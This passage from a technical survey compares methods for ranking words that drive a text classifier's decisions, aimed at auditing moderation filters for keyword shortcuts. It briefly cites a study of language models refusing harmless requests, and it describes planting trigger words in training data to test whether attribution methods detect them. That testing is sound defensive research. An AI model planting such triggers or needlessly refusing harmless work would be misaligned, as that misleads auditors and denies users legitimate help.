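For "kill", the roots are 4, 2 and 0, so the shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their entropy is 0.64, which is 58% of the maximum of 1.10, so the weight is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. The weights reverse the order of the three words and put "hotline" first. "Hotline" could well be a shortcut if many training posts about self-harm quoted a crisis line's number.

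To make a list for each class, van der Linden and colleagues keep the weight and replace the global importance with the root for that class. "Kill" then scores 1.68 on the list for violence and 0.84 on the list for self-harm.

The rule ranks "kill" lower because the word is evidence for two classes, and it would also lower a shortcut that pointed to two classes. This matters for filters that split harm into many classes. With ten harmful classes and one allowed class, a word that is equally important in all ten harmful classes and irrelevant in the allowed one gets a weight of only 0.04, although it separates blocked from allowed content perfectly. An auditor can avoid this by running the ranking twice, once with the original classes and once with all harmful classes merged into one.

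The square roots also make the shares more even than the sums. For "football" in the opening example, the sums are 33 for blocked posts and 3 for allowed ones, but the shares are 77% and 23%, which gives a weight of 0.22. Without the roots, the shares would be 92% and 8%, and the weight would be 0.59. The word with an attribution of 0.30 everywhere gets a weight of 0 in both cases, so the rule still separates the two words, but less sharply than it would without the roots.

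In van der Linden and colleagues' deletion test, homogeneity weighting beat the mean on the newsgroup posts but did slightly worse on the positive and negative sentences. They suggest that the number of classes explains the difference. With 20 topics, a word that matters for a few of them has low attributions in explanations of the rest, which lowers its mean. The explanation is plausible, but they used only one network per task, so the small difference on the sentences could be chance.

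They also plotted the ten highest-ranked words for each of eight newsgroups, placing words with similar meanings close together. LIME's global importance mixed topical words with punctuation and common words. The mean produced distinct clusters for a minority of the groups, and homogeneity weighting did so for most of them. In a plot like this, a ranking looks better when its top words are related, such as terms from hockey. A shortcut like "Posting", which LIME found in the posts about atheism, would appear far from the cluster, so distinct clusters are poor evidence that a ranking would find such a shortcut.

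### Words that occur once or twice

A word that occurs in a single text has all its influence in one class, so its entropy is 0 and its weight is 1, the same as for "hotline". Van der Linden and colleagues noticed this problem, so they multiply the weight by the global importance instead of ranking words by entropy alone, but this doesn't solve it. "Football", with its 120 posts, scores 6.0 × 0.22 = 1.31. A word that occurs in three blocked posts with an attribution of 0.60 in each scores 1.34 and ranks higher. If the two classes are equally common, three random posts fall into the same class a quarter of the time, and a large collection contains thousands of words that occur in three posts.

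The simplest remedy is to drop words that appear in too few texts. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) did this in *Class Explanations*, a study of a classifier that assigns speeches in the Swedish parliament to one of two parties. They used LIME to explain its decisions on 2,000 speeches, collected the ten most influential words from each correctly classified speech, and dropped every word that appeared in two speeches or fewer. This removed about a third of the candidates, leaving 1,456 words for one party and 1,334 for the other.

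A gentler remedy is to add a constant to each class's sum before computing the shares. Adding 1 to both sums lowers the weight of the three-post word from 1 to 0.05, but that of "football" only from 0.22 to 0.18. The auditor should then rescale the entropy by its theoretical limits, 0 and the logarithm of the number of classes. If the lowest measured entropy were used instead of 0, the most concentrated word would get a weight of 1 again, however rare it was.

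Statisticians have a ready-made version of this idea, which *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) applies to attributions. The paper is about a detector of machine-written dialogue. It puts words that pushed towards "AI" in one collection and words that pushed towards "human" in another, then ranks the words with a log-odds ratio that Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn published in 2008. Suppose a word occurs y₁ times in one collection and y₂ times in the other, and both collections are equally large and much larger than these counts. The score is then approximately

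$$z = \frac{\ln\frac{y_1 + \alpha}{y_2 + \alpha}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_1 + \alpha} + \frac{1}{y_2 + \alpha}}}$$

The numerator measures how unevenly the word is divided between the two collections, and the denominator measures how uncertain that result is. The constant α stands for occurrences that the analyst assumes in advance, and in the full version it is larger for words that are common in general. With α = 0.5, a word that occurs once in one collection and never in the other scores 0.7, while a word with 110 occurrences in one and 10 in the other scores 7.3. This form of the formula uses only the sign of each attribution, so a word that always moves the classifier's score by 0.01 ranks as high as a word with the same counts that always moves it by 0.50. The auditor therefore has to look at the mean attribution too.

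### Classes of unequal size

Because harmful text is rare, a random audit sample will contain far more allowed posts than blocked ones. In a sample of 9,800 allowed posts and 200 blocked ones, a word with an attribution of 0.01 in every post has sums of 98 and 2. The square roots of these sums are in a ratio of 7 to 1, so the shares are 0.875 and 0.125, and the weight is 0.46. The weight ought to be 0, because the word has the same influence in every post.

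The opposite error also occurs. Suppose "football" appears in 50 blocked posts and 50 allowed posts, with an attribution of 0.30 in each. That is a quarter of the blocked posts but only about half a percent of the allowed ones, so the word strongly marks the blocked class. But its weight is 0, because its attributions add up to the same total in both classes.

Dividing each class's sum by the number of texts in that class before taking the root corrects this problem and swaps the two words' weights.

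| Word | Sum, allowed | Sum, blocked | Weight from sums | Weight from class means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word with 0.01 in every post | 98 | 2 | 0.46 | 0 |
| "football" | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.46 |

*Global explainability in aligned image modalities* (2021) deals with imbalance in a similar way. It averages the explanations within each label and then takes an unweighted average over the labels, so common labels don't dominate the result.

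Class means make the problem of rare words worse, however. When 98% of posts are allowed, each blocked post counts 49 times as much as an allowed one. Chance can also produce false markers of the allowed class. At the same 98% rate, a word that is unrelated to the decision and occurs in 34 posts has an even chance of never occurring in a blocked one. An auditor who can choose the texts should therefore collect many more blocked posts and then, if there are enough posts, apply the minimum count to each class separately.

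The image paper also leaves out every image that the model did not correctly assign to the label, because explanations of these images tend to be noisy. Saynova and colleagues also use only correct decisions in their main analysis, though they note that the method works on errors too. Errors are too valuable to leave out when looking for shortcuts, because they include the cases where a shortcut does harm, such as a harmless football post that the filter blocked. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, computes separate SHAP rankings for harmless texts that a service flagged and hateful texts that it passed. "Gay" and "jews" are among the words that contributed most to false alarms by OpenAI's service. The paper also groups words with very similar embeddings, such as "women", "woman" and "female", and averages the attributions within each group, so that scores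 for rarer words draw on more texts. Ranking words separately by error type requires correct labels for the audit texts, whereas homogeneity weighting needs only the filter's decisions.

### Words that push the same way in every class

Homogeneity weighting ignores the signs of the attributions. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of blocked and allowed posts, and a word occurs in 100 of each, adding 0.30 to the probability of "blocked" every time. Its attributions sum to 30 in each class, so its shares are equal and its weight is 0. A strong keyword shortcut may behave this way because it also raises the score of harmless posts, often without taking them over the threshold.

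An auditor can correct this by grouping the attributions by the class they push towards, regardless of the class of the post. The word then has a sum of 60 towards "blocked" and 0 towards "allowed", and its weight is 1. Saynova and colleagues use this grouping, sorting words into one set per party by the sign of the attribution. A word can appear in both sets, as the Swedish word for the government's budget bill did, probably because the parties mentioned it in different contexts.

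With the signs restored, LIME's global importance is no longer a good number to multiply by the weight, because it favours frequent words. If "the" adds 0.01 towards "blocked" in each of 6,000 posts, it gets a weight of 1 because all of its influence points one way. Its score of 7.7 puts it back above "football", which pushes towards "blocked" in all of its 120 posts and scores 6.0. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) traces the same bias to noise that adds up over many occurrences. Multiplying the weight instead by the mean, calculated with 10 added to the number of texts, puts "football" back on top.

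In a two-class filter, entropy adds little after these corrections. An auditor can add up a word's signed attributions and divide by 10 plus the number of texts containing the word. Attributions in opposite directions cancel, so a word like "not" drops to the bottom of the ranking without any weighting. This is consistent with van der Linden and colleagues' finding that the mean was competitive on a two-class task. The auditor should still keep the separate positive and negative sums, because attributions also cancel for a word that is a shortcut to opposite classes in different contexts.

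With more than two classes, the auditor needs the attributions for every class's score. Let m_jc be the average attribution of word j for the score of class c, over all texts that contain the word. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) computes such signed averages for a classifier of students' conversations. For each class, it takes the 20 words with the largest averages in either direction and lists the positive and negative ones separately. A natural extension is to subtract the average for the other classes. For C classes, this gives

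$$d_{jc} = m_{jc} - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} m_{jc'}$$

The subtraction is essential when the auditor explains raw scores. A word that adds 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 to the raw scores of three classes looks important on all three lists, but its differences are only 0, −0.15 and 0.15. If the auditor explains probabilities instead, the subtraction doesn't change the order of the words within a class. Probabilities always add up to 1, so a word's attributions sum to zero across the classes, and the difference is m_jc multiplied by C/(C − 1).

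The auditor should compare scores for different classes, not average attributions in different groups of posts. If the auditor averages the push towards "blocked" separately over blocked and allowed posts, then subtracts one average from the other, the word that adds 0.30 everywhere gets a difference of 0, which is the same mistake the signs were meant to fix.

### Separate rankings without a comparison

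Several other methods produce a list of words for each class but make little or no comparison between the classes. *NormLIME* averages a word's LIME weights over the set E_c of explanations that use the word and belong to texts the classifier put in class c:

$$S_{jc} = \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{i \in E_c} \frac{|a_{ij}|}{\sum_k |a_{ik}|}\,|a_{ij}|$$

The fraction is the word's share of the total influence in that explanation. If a word has a weight of 0.30 and the weights in the explanation add up to 0.60, it contributes 0.30 × 0.30/0.60 = 0.15. If they add up to 3.00, it contributes 0.30 × 0.30/3.00 = 0.03. The formula gives higher scores to words that dominate the texts they occur in, but a word that dominates texts of every class would be near the top of every list.

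The main evidence for *NormLIME* is a survey about images. Its developers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used four methods to picture the pixels that mattered for each digit. They recruited people with graduate degrees through an online labour market and asked them which picture best highlighted the pixels that distinguish a digit from the other nine. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they had 83 respondents. *NormLIME* received 939 votes (57%), LIME 438, and two gradient methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad, 151 and 132.

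This doesn't tell an auditor much about finding shortcuts. Digits sit in the middle of the image, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every picture of a 3, while the meaning of a word depends on its sentence. More importantly, people judged the pictures by what they already knew about digits, so a method that correctly revealed a network's reliance on an irrelevant corner pixel would probably have lost votes.

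A second test removed the pixels ranked least important and retrained the network. Removing half the pixels by *NormLIME*'s ranking did not increase the error, and SHAP's ranking did equally well. When 60% or more of the pixels were removed, SHAP and LIME did better than *NormLIME*. Retraining measures which features a new network needs to solve the task, but an auditor wants to know which features the existing network relies on. These can differ if the existing network has learned a shortcut that another network could do without.

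Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, use attention weights, the numbers with which a network decides how much each word contributes to its representation of a text. For each class, they add up a word's attention weights over the texts that the network put in that class, and divide by the word's frequency in the whole training set plus a constant γ:

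$$P_{jc} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_c} \alpha_{ij}}{f_j + \gamma}$$

Here α_ij is the attention that word j receives in text i, and f_j is its frequency. Since f_j includes occurrences in every class, a word spread over five classes gets a lower score in each, which is a mild form of class-specific weighting. The constant reduces the scores of rare words. Shi and colleagues set it to 1,000 when testing whether the keywords mattered to the classifier. A constant that large would hide many keyword shortcuts. A word that occurs 20 times with an average attention of 0.5 scores 0.01, while a word that occurs 2,000 times with an average of 0.1 scores 0.07 if all its occurrences are in one class.

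The method did find some common shortcuts that nobody had planted in the data. In a set of news articles, "boston" and "massachusetts" were among the top words for business, which Shi and colleagues traced to the many business articles from *The Boston Globe*. In film reviews, the numbers 7, 8 and 9 marked the positive class because reviewers often mention the rating they gave.

The numerical test is less convincing. A simple classifier built from the keyword scores agreed with the original network on 84% to 86% of test texts. Two reasonably accurate classifiers will agree on most texts even if they use different words, so this figure doesn't establish that the keywords caused the network's decisions. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't distinguish a word that supports a decision from one that opposes it.

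Averaging scores separately for each class may not be enough to find the words that mark one class. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that uses adjectives as features to distinguish hate speech, speech that counters hate, and neutral speech. When the researchers averaged the adjectives' activations within each class, the important adjectives often overlapped between classes. Adding a training penalty that encouraged class-specific adjectives reduced the overlap. But this method trains a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone auditing a filter already in use.

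### Lowering common words by their frequency

*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) uses a cheaper adjustment that doesn't involve classes. To find the words that cause language models to refuse harmless requests, it computes integrated gradients and divides each word's score by the word's frequency in English:

$$\text{AdjIG}_i(x) = \frac{\text{IG}_i(x)}{\text{freq}(x_i)^{\beta}}$$

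The paper sets β to 1. This removes "the" from the top of the list, but also any shortcut that is a common word. If "how" is 1,000 times as frequent as "hotline", it needs 1,000 times the attribution to reach the same rank. With β = 0.5, it would still need about 32 times as much. Question words, which are associated with the harmless label in WildGuard's training data, could not appear near the top.

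Some evidence suggests that common words deserve attention. Saynova and colleagues divided the speeches according to whether the ten words in their explanations were mainly political terms or mainly general vocabulary. The classifier was right on 88% of the speeches with political explanations and 79% of the others. The political group had only 211 speeches, and the others may have been harder to classify. Still, the difference is consistent with general vocabulary being a less reliable cue. Class-specific weighting has an advantage here because it can keep a common word whose influence is specific to one class.

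### Contrasting the classes inside each explanation

All the rules so far leave the attributions for a single text as they are. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, make those attributions more class-specific before anyone combines them. Their method compares the network's internal activations for a text with its activations for a reference text that it considers almost certainly not in the target class, meaning that the class scores below 0.001. For word i and target class c, the attribution is

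$$I_i = \sum_{\ell} \hat{\alpha}_i^{\ell} \sum_k \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A_{ik}^{\ell}}\,(A_{ik}^{\ell} - R_{ik}^{\ell})$$

A is the activation for the text at layer ℓ, R is the activation for the reference, and α̂ is the average attention the word receives. Subtracting R removes activity the two texts share, which is unlikely to be specific to the class. The program repeats the calculation with 30 references per class and tests each set of attributions by deleting the highest-ranked words. It then averages the sets that produce an unusually large fall in the class's probability.

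On four collections of reviews, *Contrast-CAT* identified influential words better than the strongest competing methods. Deleting its highest-ranked words lowered the probability, on average, 1.3 times as much as deleting the runner-up's. Results were best with references from other classes and worst with references from the target class, which supports the idea behind the subtraction. But the method selects its attributions with one deletion test and Han and colleagues evaluate it with another, so part of its advantage may come from that selection. The comparison also left out integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values. All the tests concern explanations of single texts, and it is still unknown whether rankings built from these scores would be better at finding shortcuts.

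### Words that stay important when the classifier is retrained

Some words rank highly because of accidents in training. *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) presents Stable Attribution Class Explanation, a method that removes these words by training the classifier many times.

1. Split the labeled texts at random into a training part and a validation part, and train the classifier from a random starting point for its final layer.
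2. Explain its correct decisions on the validation part with integrated gradients, keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each text, and average each word's scores for each class.
3. Repeat both steps 100 times, and keep only words that made the selection in more than 70% of the runs. Drop words that occur in fewer than five texts.

Rönnqvist and colleagues applied the method to 38,760 web texts in eight classes, such as how-to pages, opinion and song lyrics, using a multilingual language model called XLM-R. Without the stability filter, the ten highest-ranked words for informational texts included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears". The ten scored between 0.79 and 0.93, but each had been selected in only one or three of the 100 runs. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th, with a score of 0.56. To collect 100 stable words for a class, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940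 on average.

Rare words account for some of the extreme instability that these figures seem to show. The validation part contains about a third of the texts, so a word that occurs in a single text can be selected in only about a third of the runs, even if every retrained classifier treats it identically. A minimum count removes many of the same words with a tiny fraction of the computation.

The stable lists were fairly distinctive. On average, 83% of the top 100 words for each class belonged to that class alone, compared with 91% for a linear classifier and 30% for a method that only counts words. Rönnqvist and colleagues had used this measure and two others to help choose their method's settings, which gave the method some advantage. No word passed the filter for the spoken text class. The classifiers recognised that class poorly, and their accuracy on it varied widely between runs.

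The filter does not separate shortcuts from legitimate words. The stable list for song lyrics includes "lyricsmode", the name of a lyrics website, and the list for opinion includes four days of the week. Both look like traces of the pages the texts came from. If the same false association is in the training data every time, all the retrained classifiers will learn it, so a shortcut caused by data collection can be very stable.

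Selecting keywords by their stability over retrained models can mislead an audit of one deployed filter. Rönnqvist and colleagues state that their method explains a classifier configuration, meaning a type of network with its training settings, and not a particular trained network. Suppose 40 of 100 retrained versions learn to rely on "football". The stability check discards the word, although there is a 40% chance that the deployed version relies on it. If it does, an auditor who followed the stable list would miss a shortcut that blocks real posts. Conversely, a word that 90 versions rely on may have no effect in the deployed one. Outside auditors usually can't retrain the filter anyway, because they have neither its training data nor its exact settings.

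Filtering for stability may also work less well for the allowed class. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) uses an artificial task in which every text of one class contains the name "John", while texts of the other class have a random word in its place. Explanations from retrained models, computed by passing the output score back through the network layer by layer, agreed significantly less for the class without a marker word. In many moderation datasets, texts are likewise labelled "allowed" because they lack something. A stability filter could therefore discard more words for the allowed class, including words that help harmful posts get through.

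An auditor can check how stable the ranking is without retraining the filter, by varying the texts. For example, the auditor can draw 100 random halves of the audit set, compute the class-specific ranking on each, and count how often each word makes the top 50. The attributions need computing only once, so repeating the ranking adds little computation. A word that ranks high because of two or three odd posts will drop out of the top 50 in many of the halves, while a shortcut that only this version of the filter has learned will stay in. Retraining is useful later, when the operator wants to know whether a new version trained on the same data would have the same fault.

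## Tests with planted keywords

Nobody knows in advance which shortcuts an ordinary classifier has learned, so it is hard to tell whether a ranking has missed any. Comparing the ranking with words that people mark as evidence doesn't help, because people would leave a shortcut unmarked. Researchers therefore plant a cue in the training data and check whether an attribution method finds it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends such tests because they provide a ground truth about what the model relies on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) used such datasets to find faults in several common methods, and they advise testing new methods the same way before using them.

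### How to build a test

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure for text classifiers.

1. Choose a cue, such as a single word that always goes with the label "toxic".
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the cue, and give each copy the label that the cue prescribes. Make a test set in the same way, with the cue in every text.
3. Train one classifier on the original texts plus the altered copies, and a second one, the clean model, on the original texts alone.
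4. Confirm that the first classifier learned the cue. It should label almost every text in the new test set as the cue prescribes, while the clean model should do no better than chance.
5. Score the words of each test text with the attribution method.
6. Measure how close to the top the planted words come.

The clean model's result in step 4 matters as much as the first classifier's. If the clean model also did well, something other than the cue would predict the labels, and the first classifier might be using that instead.

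For step 6, Bastings and colleagues use two measures. The first is precision at k, where k is the number of planted words in a text:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|T_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

D is the test set, T_k(x) contains the k highest-scoring words of text x, and G(x) contains the planted words in x. Because T_k(x) and G(x) are the same size, precision equals recall, the share of planted words that the method found. Precision and recall can differ when the method ranks a whole vocabulary, because the auditor reads many more words than there are shortcuts. If a researcher plants 20 words and 15 of them reach the top 100, recall is 75% and precision is 15%. Recall is more useful in this case because an auditor can discard a harmless word but can't examine a shortcut that is missing from the list.

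The second measure is the mean rank, which is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find all the planted words. If a text contains two planted words at ranks 1 and 3, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 3. If the second word is at rank 40 instead, precision is still 0.5 but the rank is 40, and few people would read that far.

A rank doesn't show how far a planted word stands out from the others. One measure of separation is the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen planted word scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary word. Another is Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by their typical spread:

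$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

If both groups follow a normal distribution, a d of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92, a d of 4 to 0.998, and a d of 6 to more than 0.9999. Two methods can therefore have nearly perfect AUCs and still differ widely in d. A larger d helps an auditor who has to choose a cutoff from a handful of examples.

### Nonsense tokens in two kinds of network

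Bastings and colleagues planted cues in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were labelled toxic. They trained BERT classifiers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. Some cues were single tokens, and others required two tokens in the same text.

The most demanding cue was an ordered pair of tokens. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a summary by two of the researchers, illustrates it with the invented tokens "zeroa" and "onea". A review containing both is labeled negative if "zeroa" comes first and positive if "onea" does. Other training reviews contain only one of the tokens and keep their original label, so neither token alone predicts the label.

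Adding the altered copies made each training set 20% larger. Every classifier trained on these sets gave at least 99.7% of the texts in its cue test set the label paired with its cue, compared with 50% for the clean models. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a normal accuracy test would have shown little sign of the problem.

The table shows precision on the Wikipedia comments, the dataset closest to moderation. "Gradient length" is the square root of the sum of the squared components of the gradient for a word's embedding. "Gradient times input" multiplies each component of that gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. The placeholder baseline for integrated gradients replaces each word with a mask or "unknown word" token.

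| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.69 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

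Gradient length worked best for BERT. Its precision was at least 0.96 in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and cue, and 0.87 in the ninth. It was among the worst methods for the LSTM on the comments. Only some combinations of method and network make single tokens easy to find, although Filippova and Ebert describe them as easy. Integrated gradients, with the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, failed to rank the planted token first in 59% of the comments that BERT classified.

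Implementation settings also affected the results. When Bastings and colleagues explained BERT's probability instead of its raw score, integrated gradients with the placeholder baseline scored 0.27 on the single token instead of 0.69. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference in most cases. LIME's precision on the same cue rose from 0.67 with 100 copies per text to 0.98 with 1,000, and using 3,000 added little.

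These results weaken the case for integrated gradients as the default for filters built on BERT. An operator who can train models should run a planted test on the same type of network as the deployed filter before choosing a method. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.99 is too large to dismiss for that reason. The cues were also unusually easy to learn because they never occurred in the original texts, always determined the label, and appeared in about one training text in six.

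### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted rarer cues that could plausibly arise by accident. They replaced actors' names in excerpts from film reviews so that one actor appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. They used four such pairs, including Morgan Freeman (positive) and Adam Sandler (negative). For each pair, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label the excerpts.

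When the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 72, average accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original actor and 54% with the "negative" one. On negative reviews, average accuracy fell from 70% to 33% when the "positive" actor appeared. At a frequency of 0.1%, a name that matched its class only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy on reviews of the opposite class by 4 points on average.

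Eshuijs and colleagues then looked inside the network. Language models of this kind contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A few heads in the last layers attended to the planted name and pushed the answer towards its label. The researchers used this to build head-based token attribution. At the last position in the prompt, where GPT-2 gives its answer, they select the heads whose output favours one label over the other by more than a threshold. The score of token i adds up what those heads copy from it:

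$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{(\ell,h)} A_i^{\ell h}\; \text{LD}\big(x_i^{\ell-1}W^{\ell h}\big)$$

A is the attention weight from head h in layer ℓ to the token, x is the network's internal activation for the token, and W is the matrix that the head applies to x. LD is the difference that the result produces between the two labels' raw scores. A token with an attention weight of 0.4 and a label difference of 2.0 thus adds 0.8. The method needs one run of the network per text and no gradients, whereas LIME needs at least a thousand runs.

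Eshuijs and colleagues compared head-based attribution with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews. They scored the name in each review twice, first with the "negative" actor and then with a neutral name of the same gender and number of word pieces. Head-based attribution and LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. Those two methods had about equal AUCs, but head-based attribution had the higher Cohen's d, so its results depended less on the exact cutoff.

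A name usually consists of several pieces, so the researchers tried scoring each name by its highest piece score and by the sum of its piece scores. The choice made a small and inconsistent difference. The sum usually worked well for head-based attribution, while the maximum was sometimes better for the other two methods. The test may understate the difference because the neutral names matched the planted ones in length. Suppose a planted name has three pieces with absolute scores of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05, and an unimportant phrase has six pieces with 0.10 each. The maximum gives 0.60 for the name and 0.10 for the phrase, but the sum gives 0.70 and 0.60. In an audit, where words differ in length, adding absolute scores would favour long words, which is another reason to keep the signs.

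Head-based attribution also tends to give high scores to the later pieces of a phrase. In a review ending in the rating "4/10", it put most of the weight on "10", because the network can only determine the rating after processing both numbers. A ranking of single words would list "10" without showing that it stood for a bad rating. Eshuijs and colleagues warn of a related problem in texts that the network processes properly. The network may gather information from the text at the final token, such as a full stop, which then gets a high score although the evidence lies elsewhere. Over thousands of texts, this could push punctuation up the list again.

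Since the test compared names only with other names, it doesn't show whether "Adam Sandler" would outrank "terrible" in the same review. It also used absolute scores, so it couldn't show whether the methods correctly identified which label the name made more likely.

### False alarms and the clean model

An attribution method may give a planted word a high score because the word is rare or looks odd in its sentence, even if the classifier doesn't rely on it. A test with only the planted model would count this as a success. Researchers have to score the same words in the same texts with a clean model to find out how often this happens. If 16 of 20 planted words reach the top 100 for the planted model and 12 reach it for the clean one, recall for the planted model is 80%, but most of those words would have been on the list anyway.

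Neutral names like those in the film-review test control for a name's position and length, but a clean model is still needed because GPT-2 may have associated Adam Sandler with bad reviews before anyone planted a keyword. Bastings and colleagues trained clean models but used them only to confirm that the cue was necessary, so their precision figures don't measure false alarms.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured false alarms directly, though in image classifiers. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every image of one class carried a planted cue (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background).

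They also measured how strongly a network relied on the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network didn't assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and calculated the share that switched to that class. A network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. An auditor could test a moderation filter the same way, by adding "football" to allowed posts and calculating the share that the filter then blocks.

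Adebayo and colleagues took images that all contained the planted tag and compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity equals 1 for identical images and is far below 0.1 for unrelated ones. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

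| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands | relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | clean | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | clean | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

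In the dog pictures, integrated gradients highlighted the tag almost as clearly when the network ignored it (0.77) as when the network relied on it (0.79). Plain gradients highlighted it slightly more when the network ignored it. Someone who tested only networks that relied on the tag would have concluded that these methods work well. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores both for networks that relied on the tag and for those that ignored it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

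The paper focuses mainly on users who don't know what the cue is. Such a user may look only at images without the tag, where no attribution map can highlight it. On these images, the maps from the two kinds of network did differ, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, but a user couldn't tell from the difference that a hospital tag caused it.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, tested the problem more directly. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, usually with some form of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it for use. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about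 possible cues. The maps seem to have made participants somewhat more cautious without leading them to reject the faulty classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw scores for named concepts, including the cue.

A ranking of words avoids part of this difficulty. It covers every text in the audit set, so auditors don't have to guess which ones to inspect, and each entry is a specific suspected cue. But the cue still has to occur in the audit set. If a word appears in one post in 5,000, a random sample of 10,000 posts has a 13.5% chance of not containing it, and will most likely contain it too few times to pass a minimum count. Ranking words also doesn't prevent false alarms. If an attribution method gives high scores to odd-looking words regardless of their effect on the classifier, averaging over more texts makes the false result look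 more certain.

### Why a classifier may ignore a planted cue

A classifier may not learn a planted cue, even one that predicts the label perfectly. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in 0.1% of the training reviews, or about 24, GPT-2 learned two of the four name pairs. For those two, accuracy on negative reviews fell by about 15 points when the "positive" actor appeared. For the other two, it changed by less than 1 point. At 0.3%, GPT-2 learned all four pairs.

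Frequency is only part of the explanation, because networks also pick up some features more readily than others that predict the same label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). The researchers varied the two independently in generated data and found that deep networks relied more on the available features than the statistically best classifier would, and sometimes preferred an available feature to a more predictive one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image datasets, where the labelling rules that networks learned from shortcuts had higher availability than the correct labels. Availability also rose when the researchers made a planted patch stronger.

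Under the usual training method, a strong feature can keep a network from learning a weaker one. Each training text pushes up the raw score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. Suppose all harmful prompts in a training set are commands and all harmless ones are questions, and a researcher inserts "zeroa" into half of the harmful prompts. At the start, p is about 0.5, so the push is also about 0.5. If the network quickly learns to recognise commands and p reaches 0.99, the push falls to 0.01, which leaves almost no training signal for learning "zeroa".

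An attribution method that ranks "zeroa" low for this network is correct, but without step 4 of the procedure, the researcher would record a failure. The researcher can find out which cue the network follows by adding "zeroa" to questions. If the network still classifies those prompts as harmless, it relies mainly on the form of the sentence.

Bastings and colleagues set the labels of their altered copies at random, so only the planted tokens predicted them. Even a glowing review could be labeled negative if it contained the tokens for that label. This is a clean way to test attribution methods, but it is little help in predicting which shortcuts a filter will learn from ordinary data. The actor names, by contrast, appeared in reviews whose wording also predicted the label. It is still unclear why GPT-2 did not learn two of the name pairs as shortcuts at 0.1%. Some names may be weaker cues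 than others, or the result may be chance, since only one model was trained for each pair and frequency.

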